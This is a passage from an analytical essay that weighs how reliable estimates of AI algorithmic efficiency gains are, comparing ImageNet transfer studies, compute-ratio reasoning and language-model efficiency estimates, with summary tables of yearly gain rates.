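The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. From least to most accurate, they were AlexNet, VGG-19, MobileNet V3, DenseNet-161, Inception v3, ResNet-152, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet V2. Accuracy was far lower, at about 40% for AlexNet and 60% for EfficientNet V2, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But when Salaudeen and Hardt divided each model's score by AlexNet's on the same dataset, the relative scores on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99 and fell close to a line with a slope of 1.01.

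This is the best evidence that the methods themselves improved, since the networks were trained without any of ImageNet's images or labels. But the training images still came from the web, so *ImageNot* doesn't test the feature that Fang and colleagues blame for poor transfer. It also keeps the number of classes at 1,000, and that number also affects transfer.

### Designs chosen on ImageNet at equal compute

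Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, tested whether the best architecture for ImageNet is also the best for other datasets. They randomly generated 500 architectures, each needing between 360 and 400 million FLOPs per image, about the same as EfficientNet-b0. They trained each architecture from random weights on ImageNet and, separately, on eight other datasets, using the same number of epochs for every architecture on a given dataset. Because the architectures needed nearly equal compute, those that ranked higher on a dataset were also more efficient on it.

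The middle column of the table gives the rank correlation between errors on each dataset and errors on ImageNet. For the last column, Tuggener and colleagues replaced ImageNet with a reduced version that has about as many classes as the dataset it is compared with.

| Dataset (number of classes) | Correlation with ImageNet | Correlation with reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Insect species (291) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
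| Skin lesions (7) | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs (9) | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete (2) | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes (6) | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines (2) | −0.44 | 0.29 |

Performance on ImageNet is an excellent guide to the best network design for classifying insects, but for natural scenes and power lines it is worse than choosing at random. The result for images of concrete means little, because nearly every network solved that task. Much of the disagreement between datasets comes from the number of classes rather than the subject of the photographs. The ranking of designs on a two-class version of ImageNet was almost unrelated to their ranking on the full dataset. Cutting the number of images while keeping all 1,000 classes changed the ranking much less.

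Network depth explains part of this. The best designs for ImageNet had at least ten blocks of layers, while shallower ones did best on power lines, natural scenes and CIFAR-100. Deep networks also had higher errors on the training images of these three datasets, so they weren't overfitting. Too little training doesn't seem to be the reason either. Although 20 epochs on a dataset of 8,000 images is very little, the order barely changed when Tuggener and colleagues trained the five best and five worst designs for power lines and for scenes five times as long.

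These results don't necessarily contradict the *ImageNot* ranking, because the two experiments compared different kinds of networks. Salaudeen and Hardt compared landmark designs from a decade of research, which differ widely in accuracy and compute, while Tuggener and colleagues compared 500 random variants of one modern template. All 500 contain residual connections, which Hernandez and Brown count among the sources of the efficiency gain, so the experiment can't show that their benefit fails to transfer. It does show that the network depth and width chosen by ImageNet accuracy can be the wrong choice for other tasks. This casts doubt mainly on the last step of the 44-fold gain, from ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet-b0, which contributed a factor of 1.8.

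### Rankings are better supported than scores

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what must be true for a benchmark result to support a broader conclusion. They adapt a framework that psychologists use for intelligence and school tests, where a score alone doesn't establish ability. Concluding from an ImageNet score that image classification has progressed requires three inferences, and the conclusion is unsupported if any one of them fails.

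A generalization inference goes from accuracy on the test images to accuracy on new images from the same source. It holds if the test images are independent of the models, representative of that source and numerous enough. An extrapolation inference goes from accuracy on that source to accuracy on other benchmarks, and requires that results stay similar when the images, the classes or the scoring method change. A conceptualization inference goes from a set of benchmarks to image classification as such. More data can't settle this inference, because it depends on whether the benchmarks capture what people mean by the task. The 44-fold figure is based on ImageNet's top-5 accuracy, which is a weak point here because it counts a network as fully correct even if its five guesses for a picture of a miniature schnauzer are "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan".

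Absolute accuracy on ImageNet cannot be extrapolated to other tasks, since scores drop sharply even on slightly different images. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that rankings can be, because networks that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other benchmarks. They rely on *ImageNot* and on the study by Kornblith and colleagues, which they describe as showing that rank is almost perfectly preserved.

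That description fits the networks that reused their ImageNet weights, where the rank correlations were 0.97 and 0.99, but the correlation for retrained networks was 0.59. Their discussion of ImageNet also leaves out the results of Fang's and Tuggener's teams. There is still much better evidence that rankings carry over than that scores do, but mainly for web images with many classes, or for networks as far apart as AlexNet and its successors. The order of two good modern networks on medical or ecological images is much less certain.

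### Whether a compute ratio behaves like a ranking

The compute ratio between two methods, like their ranking, can stay the same even when both become much less accurate. But knowing which of two trained networks ranks higher isn't enough to work out the size of the ratio.

Write the ratio on some task as $R = C_{\text{old}}/C_{\text{match}}$, where $C_{\text{match}}$ is the compute at which the new method first matches the old one. A ranking of finished networks shows only that the new method is ahead after its full training compute, $C_{\text{new}}$. It must have caught up by then, so $C_{\text{match}} \le C_{\text{new}}$ and

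$$R \ge \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

If AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0 both trained for 90 epochs, the right-hand side would be 0.77/0.39, or about 2. We could then conclude from their final order only that the gain is at least 2-fold. The lower limit is weaker on *ImageNot*, where Salaudeen and Hardt scheduled 90 epochs for AlexNet and 600 for some of the newer networks. If a newer network used as much compute per image as AlexNet and trained for 600 epochs, the lower limit would be only 0.15, so the newer method could be less efficient.

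Even ranking the methods by accuracy at equal compute would not show how large the efficiency gain is. Suppose the old method reaches accuracy $h(C)$ with compute $C$, where $h$ is any increasing function, and the new one reaches $h(E \times C)$, so that it is $E$ times as efficient. The new method is then more accurate at equal compute for every $E$ above 1. It could therefore be 44 times as efficient on ImageNet but only 1.5 times as efficient on medical scans, and still rank first on both.

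*ImageNot* finds that both the ranking of networks and their improvements relative to AlexNet match those on ImageNet. The match in improvements depends on the scale, though. EfficientNet V2 scores about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both datasets, but on the probit scale its lead is 0.86 on ImageNet and 0.51 on ImageNot. The smaller lead doesn't prove that the methods improved less on ImageNot, because wrong labels there limit how high any network can score. It does mean that the relative gains match partly because they are divided by AlexNet's score.

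Converting an accuracy gain into a compute saving also requires knowing how much accuracy improves with extra compute on the new dataset. Suppose a newer method keeps the same accuracy lead on another dataset, so the methods rank in the same order. If each doubling of compute improves accuracy only half as much there, a 44-fold saving becomes about 1,900-fold (44 squared). If each doubling improves it twice as much, the saving shrinks to 6.6-fold (the square root of 44).

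A ranking that included partly trained networks would determine the compute ratio between an old and a new method, because it would show at which epoch the new method matches the fully trained old one. Salaudeen and Hardt's training runs come close to providing this. Each newer network must have passed AlexNet's 40% accuracy on ImageNot at some epoch. Multiplying the number of epochs this took by the network's compute per epoch, then comparing the result with AlexNet's training compute, would give a ratio for a second large dataset.

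## What this implies for estimates of algorithmic progress

Few forecasters care how cheaply someone can train a classifier to AlexNet's accuracy. They want the general rate at which AI methods improve, and getting there from the 44-fold ImageNet gain takes four premises:

1. Hernandez and Brown measured the compute ratio correctly on ImageNet.
2. The ratio holds for image classification in general.
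3. Image classification is representative of the tasks that matter in AI.
4. Past rates of improvement are a guide to future ones.

The evidence on overfitting, labels and distribution shift bears almost entirely on the second premise. It supports that premise fairly well for ordinary photographs but less well for medical and ecological images.

Tests on new photographs can't verify the other three premises, because they don't show whether AlexNet trained for longer than it needed to, whether object recognition improved faster than other abilities, or whether the pace will last. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they think rising investment was probably important for sustaining the rate they measured. They also cite research finding that continuing Moore's law for computer chips takes more than 18 times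 as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, the 16-month doubling time describes a period of rapidly growing effort, and progress would slow if the effort stopped growing.

### Why the figure could be too high

Thousands of researchers worked on ImageNet, so methods may have improved faster there than on tasks that nobody scores. Analysts add to this bias when they choose which benchmarks to measure. Hernandez and Brown measured only tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which people agreed that progress had been large. Progress on neglected tasks may have been very different. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey of computer science in which about half of all algorithm families (the methods for solving one problem) had improved little or not at all.

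Testing on ImageNet-V2 can't detect the bias that comes from measuring progress on a task that got unusual attention. If object recognition improved quickly because so many people worked on it, the gain would appear in full on new photographs but would still overstate progress on tasks that got less attention.

Ajeya Cotra tried to correct for this in Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast of when AI would reach human-level ability. According to the reasoning quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra started mainly from ImageNet's 16-month halving time, then lengthened it because large groups of researchers could optimize directly for ImageNet but could approach human-level AI only through proxies. The resulting forecast used algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, or a halving time of about 2.6 years. Epoch AI later estimated a 3.0-fold gain a year. Astral Codex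 Ten concludes that correcting the forecast's rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought it very close to current expectations.

The discount for benchmark tuning therefore seems to have moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Astral Codex Ten attributes the forecast's error to the choice of threshold, arguing that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target and that progress is faster on hard ones. This is doubtful for ImageNet itself, because Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives extremely fast rates only near 88% accuracy, where the estimate is least reliable. A more likely explanation is that language models, which drove AI progress after 2020, improved for reasons that could not be seen in ImageNet classifiers of the 2010s.

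### Why the figure could be too low

Hernandez and Brown believe that their method underestimates progress overall, mainly because it misses new capabilities. A threshold measure starts with the first system to reach the threshold, so it leaves out the advances that made that system possible. For example, AlexNet was far more accurate than earlier classifiers, but its compute ratio is 1 by definition. They also suggest that matching the Go program AlphaGo by simply scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. They argue that new capabilities might represent a 100-fold gain or more. These numbers are guesses, and if the older method stops improving below the threshold, the ratio has no finite value.

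Their other reasons have smaller effects. Only AlexNet's designers were aiming for AlexNet's accuracy. The study's copy of AlexNet also seems to start from better initial weights than the original did, which makes the old method look more efficient than it was. Finally, counting operations leaves out savings from less precise arithmetic and from keeping chips busier. In DAWNBench, a competition to train models at low cost, the cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, although cheaper hardware and cloud services contributed.

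These omissions matter more for forecasts of when AI will first do something new than for forecasts of how cheap an existing ability will become. Only the first kind needs an allowance for new capabilities, and nobody has measured how large that allowance should be.

### From a compute ratio to effective compute

Hernandez and Brown combine their result with an earlier OpenAI estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. For the same period they use the 25-fold efficiency gain up to ShuffleNet v2, leaving out EfficientNet because it appeared in 2019. Effective compute then grew by

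$$300{,}000 \times 25 = 7.5\ \text{million}$$

By this estimate, someone limited to 2012 methods would have needed 25 times as much compute to match the largest systems of 2018. The comparison allows the older methods more data, larger networks and some tuning, but no new ideas.

Overfitting could hardly change this total. A 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings and a 25-fold increase is 4.6, for a total of 22.8. If overfitting had made the efficiency gain look twice as large as it was, the true total would be 21.8 doublings, or a 3.75-million-fold increase.

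The calculation also assumes that the efficiency gain is the same at every scale. The 25-fold figure comes from training runs of 266 petaFLOPs or less, but the calculation applies it to runs hundreds of thousands of times larger. It applies a gain measured in object recognition to systems that played games or processed language, too. Hernandez and Brown call this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

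The efficiency rate matters much more in forecasts where the amount of hardware stays fixed. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or human researchers. Tadepalli's model draws on Erdil and Besiroglu's ImageNet estimate and on work on language models. One of its main quantities is the return on efficiency research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Acceleration can sustain itself only if this return is above 1 and AI takes over research tasks quickly enough.

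Tadepalli estimates the return at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Because the return is proportional to the rate of efficiency progress, lowering that rate by 7% would bring the central estimate down to 1. Halving a 44-fold gain over seven years lowers its growth rate by 18%. An error that would barely affect the 7.5-million-fold estimate could therefore change the conclusion about self-sustaining acceleration, if it affected all the model's efficiency estimates equally.

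### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the approach of Erdil and Besiroglu to text. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula for the loss $L$, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

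$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training text, $Y$ is the year of publication and $Y_0$ is a reference year. $E$ is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Better methods act like a larger model or more text, and both effects grow exponentially with time. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so the two growth rates add up. If effective model size doubles every $T_N$ months and effective data every $T_D$ months, effective compute doubles every

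$$T_C = \left(\frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}\right)^{-1}$$

months. Ho and colleagues put this at about eight months, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 14. That is about twice as fast as the ImageNet rate from Hernandez and Brown, and close to the nine months from Erdil and Besiroglu. It adds up to a gain of about 22,000-fold over the period.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain in experiments. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements, including the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed only 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the leading language model design before the Transformer. Multiplying the individual reductions would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

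They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. As compute $C$ increases, the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs and $C^{-0.093}$ for Transformers. Setting the two losses equal shows how the compute ratio depends on the Transformer's compute:

$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{Transformer}}} \propto C_{\text{Transformer}}^{\,0.093/0.067-1} \approx C_{\text{Transformer}}^{\,0.39}$$

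Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies the ratio by about 2.4. In the experiments, the ratio rose from 7.9 to 29 as the target loss became harder to reach.

Extending these curves to 2023 training budgets gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributes a factor of 3.7. Both gains depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6.

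The measured rate of progress then depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers whose training budget grows while their design stays the same. That design includes mixture-of-experts, a technique that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. Efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when these models are compared with LSTMs, even though no new method has been introduced, but it shows no improvement over ordinary Transformers because the advantage stays at a factor of two.

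The extrapolation is fragile because the experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOPs, while the 2023 budget is about 10²². If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOPs held fixed. The older data can't establish whether the exponents changed either, because Ho and colleagues found that formulas allowing such changes predicted held-out models nearly as well as their preferred formula.

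### Why scale dependence is a different problem

An overfitted gain shrinks on fresh data, but a gain that depends on scale can be equally large on every test set and still differ for a larger or smaller model. To detect scale dependence, researchers have to train the old and new methods with several budgets, which costs far more than collecting new test images.

Overfitting also differs from scale dependence in that it always makes progress look faster than it was. If gains depend on scale, the 44-fold gain, measured on small networks, could be too low for large ones, while a gain measured at the largest scale would be too high for someone with a small budget. Erdil and Besiroglu mention an experiment that hints at this pattern in image classification. A miniature vision Transformer did badly with no more compute than a 1989 network had used, although Transformers are among the best image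 classifiers at large scale. However, efficiency improved at a similar pace at AlexNet's and ResNet-50's accuracy, which suggests that scale matters little over that narrow range.

Scale dependence also looks like a larger problem than the change of test set. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the total efficiency gain for language models is only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOPs but 3,360-fold at 2023 compute budgets, a 170-fold difference. By comparison, the half-point that EfficientNet-B0 lost relative to AlexNet on ImageNet-V2 would reduce the ImageNet gain from 44-fold to 37-fold.

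Economists usually treat algorithms as a multiplier on training compute, so better algorithms can make up for a lack of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which algorithmic improvements help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. If compute stops growing at some level $T$, capability eventually stalls at $T^2$, however good the algorithms become. A forecast based on an efficiency rate from years of rapidly growing compute could then badly overstate what better algorithms would achieve on fixed hardware, even without any overfitting.

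### The forum critique and its replies

In a February 2026 forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact of scale. Suppose developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then only build bigger ones, and the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale. The usual method would record a tenfold algorithmic gain after 2018, although the algorithms hadn't changed. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the better balance of model size and data, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency at most about tenfold since 2018, or roughly 30% a year.

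As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open-source project that matches the 2019 language model GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient software for 2.5 and better data for 8. These factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to show that such a breakdown is possible and didn't measure them.

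One reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested many recent techniques, including Muon, a training method that the reader said gives about a twofold saving by itself. A coauthor replied that the study deliberately leaves out advances after mid-2023. Another reader doubted that the eight-month figure is an artifact, because the data include models of different sizes from different years, which should make it possible to separate the effect of time from that of scale. This objection is good in principle, but the same reader conceded that newer models also tend to use more compute, which makes the separation very noisy.

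### Later estimates

Estimates since then vary even more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI post by the eight-month study's lead author, reports that the main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* yields about 6-fold. The post's best guess for all training is 10-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. Its author also accepts that the eight-month study wrongly treated all developers as having equally good methods at any given time, which could have made the estimated rate far too high or too low.

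MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest range, 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It follows the models that reached a given level of ability with the least training compute so far, and includes improvements made after a model's initial training. Such comparisons can be very noisy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, performed about as well, and came out only a month later. That pace would amount to a gain of more than 200 million-fold over a year. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the usual accounting ignores the large model's training compute.

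Controlled experiments on small models give much lower rates. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) studies a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed data, and estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combines model designs and training texts from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better designs and training recipes cut it 3.7-fold, but together they cut it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

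| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet, fixed training images | 1.7-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, better recipes and data | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach | Small language models, fixed data | 1.6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, initial training | 2.8-fold |
| *International AI Safety Report* | AI models in general | 2-fold to 6-fold |
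| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks | 6-fold |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Matching existing abilities, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

The ImageNet rate is close to what researchers find for small language models. This makes it less likely that ImageNet is unusual and suggests that much of the gap between this rate and the higher estimates comes from scale, data and later stages of training. But the match is partly a coincidence, because Hernandez and Brown held the training images fixed, and in Patel and Han's experiments, better recipes alone reduced the compute needed by only 1.24-fold a year.

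Benchmark tuning also affects the language results. Patel and Han found that models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on an older collection of ordinary web pages, probably because the test questions resemble web text. From the speed contest, Gundlach infers a 6.8-fold gain for 2019 to 2023, compared with 2.9-fold in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Tuning to the contest could explain part of that gap, but so could useful techniques the experiments left out.

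### The errors side by side

The next table converts the main sources of uncertainty into yearly gains, so that results from different periods are comparable. The ImageNet rows start from a 44-fold gain over seven years, or 1.72-fold a year, and each changes only one thing.

| Source of uncertainty | Comparison | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the test images | EfficientNet-b0 half a point short on ImageNet-V2 | 1.72 → 1.68 |
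| Label habits | EfficientNet-b0 two points too high | 1.72 → 1.54 |
| Different photographs | Two points either way, as on ObjectNet | 1.54 to 1.91 |
| Stopping point | AlexNet stops after 62 epochs | 1.72 → 1.63 |
| Learning rate schedule | Gain two to four times smaller | 1.72 → 1.56 or 1.41 |
| Method of estimation | Fixed threshold or fitted formula | 1.7 or 2.5 |
| Threshold | 60% or 84% accuracy in the fitted formula | 2.9 or 4.7 |
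| Choice of task | ImageNet or machine translation | 1.7 or 3.9 |
| Scale | Language models at 10¹⁶ FLOPs or 2023 budgets | 1.3 or 2.1 |
| Reference method | Same Transformers compared with ordinary Transformers or LSTMs | 1.0 or 1.6 |

Some rows of the table rest on better evidence than others. The stopping point row comes from a measured training curve, whereas the overfitting, label and photograph rows rely on a rough conversion from accuracy to compute. The learning rate schedule row assumes that EfficientNet-b0 benefited as much as many other networks did, which nobody has shown. The translation rate covers only three years, and the scale row depends on a long extrapolation. The table omits missed new capabilities because there is no measurement of them.

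If overfitting, label habits and AlexNet's long training had all exaggerated the gain by the amounts in the table, the 44-fold figure would fall to about 12-fold, or 1.4-fold a year. That correction would be serious, but still smaller than the difference between ImageNet and machine translation.

Small differences in yearly rates compound. Over ten years, the original ImageNet rate gives a gain of about 220-fold, and the rate corrected for overfitting gives about 170-fold. The translation rate would give nearly 900,000-fold, if it could last that long.
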